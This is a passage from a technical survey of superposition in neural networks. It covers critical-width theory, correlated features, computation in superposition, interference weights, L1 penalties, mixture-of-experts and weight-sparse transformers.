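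The directions are the same in all of these cases. At a density of 0.01, an average input has one active feature and the code works well. At a density of 0.25, an average input has 25, and reading along the directions is close to useless. The number of directions that fit is therefore a poor guide to how many features a network can use, unless we also know how many are active at once.

Spreading the directions as widely as possible does not remove the problem. The triangle attains the Welch bound, but when all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and h is zero, just as it is when no features are active. Recovery also depends on how the features are read. Under suitable conditions, decoders that search for a sparse explanation of h can recover more active features than simple dot products can.

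### Partial and full representation

Guo and colleagues turned this argument into a theory of why their narrow models dropped some features while their wide models represented all of them. The theory predicts the width at which this change happens and the loss above and below that width.

The theory assumes n equally important, independent features that lie along directions in h. On average, Ē of them are active on an input, so each has a density of Ē/n. The strengths of active features follow a fixed distribution, uniform from 0 to 2 in the main experiments. The theory treats r features as represented by directions of equal length and the rest as absent, then chooses the r that minimizes the loss.

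Guo and colleagues' main simplification is to treat interference, the false signal on a feature, as random Gaussian noise rather than track each overlap. The variance of this noise is the number of active represented features, times the average squared strength, times the smallest mean squared overlap that r directions in m dimensions can have, which is the square of the Welch bound. To check that last factor, they trained a variant of the model in which all directions had to have the same length, and the mean squared overlap reached this minimum. At this scale, the theory can be worked out from the typical size of the overlaps, without specifying arrangements such as pentagons or antiprisms.

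Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. The cost of representing it rises with the number of active features, because they cause more noise, and falls as the model becomes wider. The balance gives a critical width m* that grows as

m* ~ Ē log(n/Ē)

This holds when Ē is much larger than 1 and much smaller than n, and it leaves out a constant of order one. With 50 active features out of 10,000, the expression is about 265. In the corresponding experiments, the models represented all features at widths of 350 and above. A width of 350 gives about 29 features per dimension. In the simplest version of the theory, m* is twice the width at which representing a feature and dropping it give the same loss. The factor of two arises because each added feature also increases the noise on all the others.

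The loss behaves differently on the two sides of m*. In the formulas below, L is the average squared error per feature, v is the strength of an active feature and σ² is the variance of v.

| Width | Loss | Effect of doubling Ē | Effect of doubling m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below m* | (Ē/n) × average of v² | Loss doubles | Little change |
| Far above m*, but far below n | (2σ²Ē²/(mn)) × log(n/Ē) | Loss rises almost fourfold | Loss halves |

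In narrow models, most of the loss comes from dropped features and so depends mainly on how often those features occur, whereas in wide models it comes from interference between features. The theory's predictions matched trained models well, though they slightly overestimated the loss of models that represent every feature. The theory assumes that interference noise is Gaussian, but training had produced overlaps between features that made large positive noise rarer than a Gaussian distribution predicts. This reduces the loss because only positive noise gets past a ReLU with a negative bias.

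Guo and colleagues also varied how often features occur, using frequencies that follow a power law. Frequent features then take up more dimensions and suffer less interference, and narrow models drop the rare ones. The model must be wider to represent every feature, but its loss is lower. This description holds only when the frequencies are moderately unequal. When a feature's frequency was inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the lengths of the directions varied continuously and the two groups disappeared.

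The theory covers only one kind of correlation, in which all features are interchangeable but some inputs have more active features than others. The more the number of active features varies between inputs, the higher the critical width. The theory does not cover the more realistic case of bundles, such as fur, ears and eyes, which tend to appear together but have little to do with corners and windows.

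### Unequal and correlated features

Changing how often one feature occurs gradually deforms the regular arrangement, and making the feature rare enough abruptly replaces it with another. Elhage and colleagues started with five features of density 0.05 in a plane, which form a regular pentagon, and changed the density of one. The other four directions moved away from it as it became more frequent and closer as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched to two antipodal pairs that left out the rare feature. The losses of the two arrangements cross at this point, as in the earlier phase changes. Training often stopped in the arrangement with the higher loss, so the researchers had to fit each model several times.

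*Toy Models of Superposition* studies correlation using sets of features that are always active together, but with independent strengths, and sets in which only one feature can be active at a time. If two features are never active together, an antipodal pair stores both in one dimension without error. Anti-correlated features therefore tend to end up in the same block, ideally in opposite directions.

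An antipodal pair works poorly for two features a and b that always occur together. Suppose they share one dimension and their strengths are uniform from 0 to 1. The pair fails when both features are active, which is now whenever either is, and the total squared error then averages 1/3. Dropping b gives about the same error if the features are rare. But the model can also give both features the weight 0.71, so that h is (a + b)/√2 and both outputs are (a + b)/2. Each output is then wrong by half the difference between a and b, and the total squared error averages only 1/12. This merges the two features into their first principal component and loses the difference between them.

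Correlated features get orthogonal directions and do not interfere when there is enough room. With less room they lie side by side, and with less still they merge. A positive overlap between features that occur together makes both readings too high, which shorter directions can partly correct, whereas a negative overlap can cancel both signals. Elhage and colleagues observed the change from side by side to merged with six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became denser, each pair gradually merged, and the densest models found the same solution as principal component analysis.

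Another model represented six features, in two correlated sets of three, in three dimensions. The features often formed an octahedron, which is three antipodal pairs at right angles to each other. Each pair had one feature from each set, so the three features within a set were orthogonal. In a larger model with two correlated sets, the features as a whole were in superposition, but those within each set were nearly orthogonal. If this also holds in real networks, methods that assume orthogonal features could work on a narrow range of inputs even where they fail on the full data.

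Correlations in the data influence which features share a dimension, so networks trained on similar data may group features alike. Researchers therefore can't rely on differences in grouping between networks to identify polysemantic neurons. That test could work if networks grouped features at random.

Shi and colleagues describe more recent models by Prieto and colleagues in which correlated features help to reconstruct one another and form clusters and cycles, particularly when the layer is narrow or training penalises large weights.

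### Small datasets

The experiments described so far generate new inputs throughout training. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the ReLU output model on a fixed set of T examples. Each input had 10,000 features with a density of 0.001, so about ten were active, and was rescaled to length one. Most of the models had only two hidden dimensions.

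With small datasets, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon. Henighan and colleagues applied the formula for D to these vectors and found that each example had a dimensionality of 2/T, as such a polygon requires. The model was storing the examples rather than the features from which they were made. It can do this because the model never receives two training examples at once, so they act like perfectly anti-correlated features. With unlimited numerical precision, the model could memorise any number of orthogonal examples of equal length this way.

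With large datasets, the model represented five features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. The five features' dimensionality was somewhat below 2/5, probably because the many ignored features still had small overlaps that added up. Between the two regimes, the models had no clear structure, and the average error on new inputs rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent, in which more data temporarily makes a model worse. A strong enough penalty on large weights removed this effect.

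Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the three regimes, but his models began to learn features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. He also varied the density and found that models with two hidden dimensions switched to learning features once the dataset contained each feature roughly ten times. Changing the penalty on large weights did not affect when they switched. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, found similar arrangements with a tenth as many features.

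A large dataset does not prevent memorisation entirely. In one of Jermyn's runs, an example that appeared five times in a dataset of 30,000 took the place of one of the five features. In another comment published with Henighan and colleagues' results, Chris Olah applied a modified version of the dimensionality measure to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A few training images had a dimensionality almost 100 times the typical value, and they tended to be oddly drawn digits. Olah was tempted to think that the network had memorised them, but he considered the evidence far from conclusive.

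## Computing with features in superposition

The narrow layer of the ReLU output model only stores features. Most layers of a real network also compute something new from the features they receive, which requires nonlinear functions. Each neuron supplies one, such as a ReLU. A network computes in superposition if it computes more nonlinear functions of sparse features than it has neurons. This is a stronger claim than saying that it stores features in superposition, and we can't test it with the ReLU output model because that model has a separate output ReLU for every feature.

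### The absolute-value model

Elhage and colleagues first tried adding a ReLU to the narrow layer of a model that still only had to reproduce its input. The ReLU was no help with this task, so the trained models avoided it where they could. For example, they used positive biases to keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. The researchers therefore switched to a task that no linear network can do, which is to output the absolute value of every feature. Active features are now uniform from −1 to 1, and the network has separate input and output weights:

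h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x = −0.6, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.6. A model with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

The main experiment had 100 features, 40 neurons and importances of 0.8ⁱ. If features don't share neurons, 40 neurons can compute 20 absolute values. When the features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the neurons became polysemantic and the model represented more features than it had neurons, though its results were approximate.

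At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic while others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron's main feature causes nearly all of its strongest activations, so someone who looked only at those would think the neuron was monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues point out that many neurons in language models look similar, with a clear meaning at high activations and a mixture of meanings at lower ones.

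The experiment does not measure how much extra computation superposition provides. Changing the sparsity changes the task, so the losses of the dense and sparse models are not comparable. The model also has a ReLU on each of its 100 outputs, which removes some of the interference. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) objects that the computation in the 2022 models is largely trivial, and that a hidden layer narrower than the input makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from compressed computation, in which a shortage of neurons pushes training towards any circuit that needs few of them.

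### Asymmetric weights and inhibition

Elhage and colleagues worked out most of the mechanism in one model with limited superposition. Suppose that a neuron handles feature 1 when it is positive and feature 2 when it is negative. The obvious choice is input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and 1. Whenever either feature is active, the other output then receives a false signal as large as the true one. The trained model instead used unequal weights, such as 2 and −1/2 at the input and 1/2 and 2 at the output:

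h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2)

The neuron adds h/2 to output 1 and 2h to output 2. With one feature active at a time, this gives the following results.

| Active feature | h | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 (correct) | 3.2 (should be 0) |
| x₂ = −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 (should be 0) | 0.8 (correct) |

Feature 2 now barely disturbs feature 1, but feature 1 disturbs feature 2 four times as much as with equal weights. Alone, this would be a bad trade, since squared error penalizes the 3.2 heavily. The model therefore has another neuron that strongly inhibits output 2 when feature 1 is active. If this neuron adds −4 when x₁ = 0.8, the total is −0.8, which the output ReLU turns into the correct value of 0. The interference is now negative, so it matters only if feature 2 is active too. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = −0.8, then h = 2 and output 2 receives 4 − 4 = 0 instead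 of 0.8.

The pattern saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron also does other work, because two neurons could handle these two cases separately. A few weights in the model did not fit the pattern. Elhage and colleagues believe these weights act as small biases that apply only under certain conditions.

### How much a layer can compute

The clearest theoretical results concern features that are either 0 or 1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task it calls universal AND. Given n such features, a network must make it possible to read off whether both features in each pair are active. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. Using a separate neuron for each pair requires n(n − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

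Their construction connects each neuron to a small random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both features 1 and 2 gives approximately the AND of those features. Suppose there are ten such neurons. If only features 1 and 2 are active, all ten output 1, so the average is 1. If only features 1 and 3 are active, the average should be 0, but each of the ten neurons that is also connected to feature 3 outputs 1 and adds 0.1 to the average. The random subsets overlap so little that the error stays below a chosen tolerance ε as long as few features are active at once.

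The number of neurons then grows only as a power of log n if each input feature has its own coordinate. If the input features are themselves in superposition, one layer needs roughly √n neurons. Deep circuits need about n^(2/3), because the construction adds a layer between steps to keep small errors from accumulating. These rates leave out powers of log n, which can be large. In the proof for the simplest case, the width is proportional to log⁸ n/ε². For n = 1,000, log⁸ n is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs, so the construction saves neurons only for much larger n. The theorems also assume that the number of active features stays fixed as n grows. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a large share of the features in real networks are sparse.

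Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights supports universal AND. A researcher could therefore read the AND of two features from a network that never uses it. They conclude that a successful linear probe (a readout that a researcher fits to a network's activations) may be weak evidence that the network uses the property being probed.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute F features. The argument is simplest for a network that must rearrange F features into a given order. If the same architecture must be able to produce any order by changing only its weights, the weights must distinguish F! possibilities, which takes at least log₂(F!) bits, or roughly F log₂ F. A network with m neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of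 bits per weight holds on the order of m² bits. It therefore needs at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons, and m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. The same limit applies to computing F chosen pairwise ANDs, even if only two inputs are ever active at once and the network makes some mistakes.

Storage has no such limit, so a layer may be able to store far more features than it can compute. The bound is nearly the best possible, because Adler and Shavit construct networks that compute any F pairwise ANDs without error using about √F log F neurons, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. When few ANDs use the same input, their method gives the two inputs of each AND the same random code, so their signals add up on the same neurons and a threshold can detect when both are present. The basic construction allows only two active inputs at once, and its size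 grows exponentially with the number allowed.

Universal AND does not violate the lower bound, even though it computes about n²/2 outputs with √n neurons or fewer. The bound comes from counting the bits needed to specify which ANDs to compute and in what order, and Universal AND leaves nothing to specify because it includes every pair. Hänni and colleagues also do not count the weights that read off each result.

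Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive more exact figures for a different quantity. They give each pairwise AND its own threshold unit and ask how wide the vector that stores the features must be. With n features in random directions, k of them active and k very small compared with n, the required width is a constant times k log n. This resembles the critical width for storage in Guo and colleagues' theory. If every unit has a threshold of 3/2, the constant is 16 when the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero, and 8 when the probability that all outputs are correct must approach one. With the best thresholds, the two constants are 4 and 2. The first criterion is more demanding because many units depend on the same feature, so one bad reading of it can produce many errors at once. A rare input that causes many errors greatly raises the expected number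 of errors but counts as only one failure under the second criterion.

### The compressed-computation dispute

Suitable weights can be constructed, but training may not produce them. Braun and colleagues (2025) appeared to have trained a model with such weights. Their model has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 sparse features, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 when active. For a feature with value x, the target output is x + ReLU(x). A residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, supplies the x, so the 50 neurons apparently have to compute 100 ReLUs.

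A model that computes 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained model reached about 0.06, and its weights did not favour any of the features. It seemed to compute all 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The model first places the 100 features along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions and later reads them back along the same directions. These directions are not quite orthogonal, and overlaps of about 0.03 are typical. The residual connection therefore delivers x plus a small mixture of the other features, and the neurons can lower the loss by correcting the mixture. An equivalent model without the residual connection has the target

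y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the correction.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this explanation by varying M. With M set to zero, the trained model no longer beat the simple solution, and as they increased the size of M, the loss fell almost linearly. When they trained a model with the mixture and then continued training without it, the loss immediately rose to at least the level of the simple solution. The neurons' input and output directions also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. The researchers did not fully reverse-engineer the model, but these experiments are strong evidence that its low loss came from the mixture and not from extra ReLUs.

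A follow-up posted in July 2026 removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. The new loss favours spreading errors evenly across features. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on half the features and none on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, but the average fourth power is 0.5 in the first and 0.41 in the second.

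With squared error, the new model still learned half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, as it did with every other exponent above 2 that the researchers tried. Each feature activated its own combination of five to seven of the 50 neurons, and the output weights identified the feature from that combination. The researchers then moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. In every such test between features with equally many neurons, the second feature had the largest output. They also rebuilt the network from these combinations and three fitted numbers, and its loss was only 13 percent higher than the original's.

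This is much better evidence of computation in superposition, because there is no mixture to exploit and the mechanism is largely known. The combinations resemble the random subsets in Hänni and colleagues' construction, although the task is different. The result depends on the loss, whereas the absolute-value model shared neurons even with squared error. This may be because the absolute-value model has ReLUs at the output, while the compressed-computation model has a linear readout.

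### Interference weights

Overlapping directions also complicate the connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the ReLU output model as a circuit meant to copy each feature to its own output. The effective weight from feature j to output i is Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which would ideally be 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. In the triangle of three features in a plane, however, every feature has a weight of −1/2 to each of the other two outputs. These connections, called interference weights, exist only because the directions overlap, and they affect what the network computes without serving any purpose in the task.

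Olah, Turner and Conerly suggest two ways to define interference weights. One compares the observed weights with those the network would ideally have without superposition and counts the difference as interference. The other removes one weight at a time and counts it as real if the loss gets clearly worse. The definitions can give different results, partly because superposition can also shrink real weights.

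Their first model had 100 features of density 0.02 in 20 dimensions, and they stopped training it early. They trained two copies with different random seeds and compared the weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in a small language model's weights from features to predicted words, which suggests that interference weights occur in that model too.

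In this model the real weights are mostly larger than the interference weights, so a simple cutoff would separate them. A second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, had to approximate a circuit with many connections of different strengths. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small ones would have removed real connections too. Testing every weight separately is possible in a toy model but impractical with ten million features, which have 10¹⁴ pairs. Measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on the output, were better at finding the most important real weights than at finding all of them.

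Another difficulty is that one weight can serve several connections. If a network has to double two features stored as an antipodal pair, a single weight of 2 doubles both. This sharing violates the assumption, made by some methods for splitting up a network, that a compressed network's weights are the sum of the weights each feature would need.

Olah, Turner and Conerly think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when asking what a network has learned to do, but they are not fully convinced. They call their work very preliminary and have low confidence in all of its claims.

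## L1 penalties on a network's own activations

A network without superposition would have no interference weights. The most direct way to train such a network is to add an L1 penalty on the hidden activations to the loss:

L + λ‖h‖₁

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Elhage and colleagues report that the penalty easily removes superposition from their toy models but increases the loss. They interpret this as the penalty eliminating features below a certain importance, especially those that don't line up with neurons. They discuss this only briefly and give no results for different values of λ. The example of two features in one dimension shows where the threshold comes from.

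### Two features with a penalty

The density is again p = 0.1, and features 1 and 2 have importances of 1 and 0.3. Each weight can only be 0, 1 or −1, and the bias supplies the average value of any feature the model drops.

The penalty depends on the average of |h|. If the model stores only feature 1, then h = x₁, which averages p/2 = 0.05. If it stores both features as an antipodal pair, then h = x₁ − x₂. Exactly one feature is active with probability 0.18, in which case |h| averages 1/2. Both are active with probability 0.01, in which case |h| averages 1/3. The overall average is 0.18/2 + 0.01/3, or about 0.0933.

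| Setting | Reconstruction loss | Penalty | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing | 0.0401 | 0 | 0.0401 | 0.0401 | 0.0401 |
| Store feature 1 | 0.0093 | 0.05λ | 0.0143 | 0.0243 | 0.0443 |
| Antipodal pair | 0.0022 | 0.0933λ | 0.0115 | 0.0302 | 0.0675 |

The antipodal pair has the lowest total up to λ ≈ 0.16. From there to λ ≈ 0.62, keeping only feature 1 is best, and above that, storing nothing is best. In the middle range, the penalty removes superposition, but the reconstruction loss is about four times as high as before.

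If both features have an importance of 1, no value of λ makes it best to keep exactly one feature. The antipodal pair is best up to λ = 0.625, and above that it is best to store neither feature.

These thresholds have little to do with overlap. If the model gets a second neuron, each feature can have its own, and the penalty is 0.1λ. This is slightly more than for the antipodal pair, whose opposite signals partly cancel when both features are active. With an importance of 0.3, feature 2 is still best dropped above λ ≈ 0.19, even though it no longer overlaps with anything. With equal importance and λ between 0.5 and 0.625, the total is even lowest when both features share one neuron and the other neuron is unused. The penalty depends on activity, and it reduces superposition here only because the model stores fewer features.

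When the weights are trained rather than fixed, the penalty also shortens the directions that remain. At λ = 0.16, if feature 1 is the only feature in the dimension and there is no bias, the best length for its direction is about 0.97, which makes its output about 6 percent too low.

For rare features, the threshold hardly depends on how rare they are. Dropping a feature of importance I and density p increases the reconstruction loss by about Ip/3, while storing it along one neuron adds a penalty of λp/2. The density cancels, so it is better to drop the feature when λ is above about 2I/3. A penalty on the weights works differently because it stays the same however rarely the feature occurs. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds such a penalty, the sum of the squared weights, to the problem of two features in one dimension. As the penalty gets stronger, the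 model stores one feature or none, and it is most likely to store none when the features are very sparse. The trained models only roughly matched the calculated phase diagram.

Elhage and colleagues also expect that a weak L1 penalty could reduce superposition a little while barely increasing the loss, because a slight change in the amount of superposition should not affect the loss to first order at its minimum. This assumes that the amount of superposition can change smoothly. It cannot in the two-feature example, where a penalty below 0.16 leaves both features in place and a stronger one removes feature 2 entirely. The assumption is more plausible for a network with many features of different importance, where a weak penalty would eliminate only the least important ones.

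### Directions along neurons

Features that do not line up with neurons are especially vulnerable to the L1 penalty. A direction of length one has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies along a single neuron but 10 if it is spread evenly over 100, so the penalty on the spread-out feature is ten times larger. A tenth of the λ is therefore enough to eliminate it.

The L1 penalty gives the hidden layer of the ReLU output model a privileged basis, but features can line up with neurons and still be in superposition. For example, two antipodal pairs of features can lie along the two axes of a plane. Four features then share two dimensions, even though each unit-length feature direction has an L1 norm of 1, the lowest possible for that length.

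The five directions of a pentagon cannot all lie along the two axes. If one of them does, and all have unit length, their average L1 norm is about 1.26, compared with 1 for two antipodal pairs along the axes. A moderate L1 penalty could therefore make the two pairs a better solution than the pentagon. The neurons would look tidier and the model would lose a feature, but the remaining four features would still be in superposition.

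### Evading the penalty

In the ReLU output model, the same weights write a feature into the hidden layer and read it out. Halving them halves the hidden activations h but cuts the output to a quarter, so the model cannot reduce the penalty without making its reconstruction worse.

Most networks have separate input and output weights. Elhage and colleagues note that in their absolute-value model, multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive number α and dividing its output weights by α leaves the function unchanged. If α = 0.01, the activations and the L1 penalty fall to a hundredth of their former values, but the features overlap exactly as before. The same rescaling works for a neuron with a bias if the bias is also multiplied by α.

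A small enough α makes the penalty arbitrarily small for any λ. The penalty therefore has to be combined with another constraint, such as a limit on the size of the output weights. The same is true of the L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder, which acts on the activations of a separate network.

### Polysemantic neurons despite enough room

An L1 penalty can leave neurons polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. call this incidental polysemanticity because it comes from the random starting weights and the course of training. The post *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, explains how the penalty produces it.

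The model in the post is a variant of the ReLU output model with no biases and at least as many neurons as features. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1, so the activation vector for feature i is Wᵢ and the penalty is λ‖Wᵢ‖₁. Reconstruction is perfect if all directions have length one and no two have a positive dot product. The model can meet these conditions by giving each feature its own neuron or by storing two features on one neuron as an antipodal pair.

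At the start of training, every feature has small random weights to all neurons. The reconstruction loss makes each weight grow at a rate proportional to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same rate. Leaving out a constant factor and the effects of other features, the size of feature i's weight on neuron k changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ

Suppose λ = 0.01 and the direction's squared length is 0.9. A weight of 0.3 then grows at a rate of 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005. Weights grow if they are above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²), which is 0.1 here, and shrink if they are below it. This threshold rises as the direction's length approaches one, so more weights shrink to zero until only one is left.

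The neuron with the largest starting weight for a feature is the most likely to end up representing it. Any two features share this neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so about n²/(2m) pairs collide. In half of these, both weights have the same sign, and positive interference drives at least one of them to zero. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so both features stay on the same neuron. The post therefore predicts about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

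Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest model and still four in the widest, which has 16 neurons per feature. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons.

These models have at least as many dimensions as features, so their polysemantic neurons are not evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues cite this work when they warn that a list of each neuron's meanings doesn't show how many features a layer represents or how their directions are arranged.

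The post's experiments depend on the assumption that two features never occur together. If they did, an antipodal pair would cause errors, which might prevent some pairs from forming. But once a pair exists, the L1 penalty helps preserve it. Turning one of the two directions by a small angle φ towards an unused neuron reduces their interference only in proportion to φ², but increases that direction's L1 norm by about φ, which is the larger effect.

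A ReLU on the hidden layer would rule out this kind of sharing, because the neuron could not take negative values. The post suggests that two features might also share a neuron without harm if the context shows which one is present. Lecomte et al. find that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity, so removing the penalty might not prevent it.

Because the problem arises during training, the post proposes intervening then by duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and continuing to train. Ideally, each copy would then take over one of the features. The post reports no test of this idea.

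### Steering training towards monosemantic neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* compares an L1 penalty with another way of influencing training. The main task has 512 features, each active with probability 1/64, so a typical input has about eight active features. A fixed random matrix compresses them into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons has to recover the original values. The features are in superposition in the input, but the hidden layer has twice as many neurons as there are features.

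To measure monosemanticity, the researchers activated one feature at a time and recorded each neuron's response. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two.

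The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the polysemantic ones mostly had positive biases. The researchers therefore tried starting all biases near −1. No neuron is active when the biases are that low, so the loss provides no training signal. To fix this, the researchers added a small penalty on the biases alone, which moved them gradually towards zero until neurons became active. They removed the penalty for the second half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as before.

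The researchers then trained networks with L1 penalties of several strengths and ordinary starting biases. Strong penalties hurt performance on the task, and weak ones left more neurons polysemantic. The network with negative starting biases was about as monosemantic as the best L1 network and had a lower loss. The L1 penalty changes which solutions have a low total loss, whereas the starting biases change which of several equally good solutions training finds. They point out that the two methods can be used together.

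When the network had to compute absolute values, a negative starting bias worked only with a high learning rate or a slower removal of that bias. Even the most monosemantic networks for the main task kept about as many highly polysemantic neurons as they had inputs (65 for 64 inputs and 130 for 128). The researchers found that these neurons mainly compute a linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its output.

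The effect of negative starting biases on loss also depended on the number of neurons. Networks with these biases had a slightly lower loss than the others when they had more than 512 neurons, and a slightly higher one when they had 256, 384 or 512. Abundant monosemantic neurons are therefore easiest to obtain in a layer that doesn't need superposition, but such a layer requires more computation. The researchers tried to save computation by removing connections at random before training, but removing even a modest number increased the loss considerably.

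### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model is another way to add neurons without a matching increase in computation. It divides a layer into blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each input. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that such models should have less superposition. Neurons that deal only with German text are useless on French text, so a model can skip them there. If a model computed only its active neurons, it could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones without using more computation.

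Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this prediction with toy models in which every expert is a small ReLU output model. They compared an ordinary (dense) model with 100 features and 20 dimensions to models that divide the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The average number of features per dimension across experts, weighted by how often the router used each one, fell as the number of experts rose. The dense model represented more features than it had dimensions, while the experts together tended to represent only about 20.

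As with the L1 penalty, superposition fell because the model represented fewer features. The dense model had lower loss at every sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed with more experts. But the mixture-of-experts models were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because they use only four or five dimensions on each input, while the dense model uses all 20.

In a second set of experiments, with only two or three features, Chaudhari and colleagues added experts while keeping the number of active dimensions the same. The average loss fell, and features overlapped less in the experts than in the dense model. The abrupt boundaries between dropping a feature, giving it a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension also largely disappeared. This comparison is closer to the 2022 argument, which concerns a fixed amount of computation, but the models with more experts also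 have more weights in total.

Chaudhari and colleagues describe a construction that would eliminate the trade-off. Suppose at most five features are active at once and every expert has five dimensions. A model with a separate expert for every possible set of five features could reconstruct all inputs exactly, without superposition. For 100 features this would take about 75 million experts, so real models have to group features using fewer experts.

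Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to describe features with little overlap, so even an expert without superposition could have polysemantic neurons. They are also unsure whether their results apply to large language models, many of which now use mixtures of experts. Those models have attention layers, more complicated routing and features with an unknown distribution.

### Weight-sparse transformers

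Removing connections works better if the ones to keep are selected during training. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, gradually reducing the number kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited activations so that about one in four was non-zero.

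In such a model, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading a feature over many neurons or coordinates would use up scarce connections. The restriction therefore affects the circuits between features as well as the activations.

Gao and colleagues could not count features per dimension as in a toy model, so they measured how many connections a model needs for a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of code. For each task, they removed parts of the model, replacing each part's activity with its average, until only the smallest circuit that could still do the task remained. At the same task performance, the model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well.

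One circuit with nine connections determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The second neuron could count as one feature with two values or as an antipodal pair of features that never occur together, which shows how hard it is to count features in a real network.

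Only some parts of the circuits had the same meaning across all of the training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of neurons may be inherently useful, or their models may have been too narrow.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable was still difficult. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method cannot produce interpretable frontier models.

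Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

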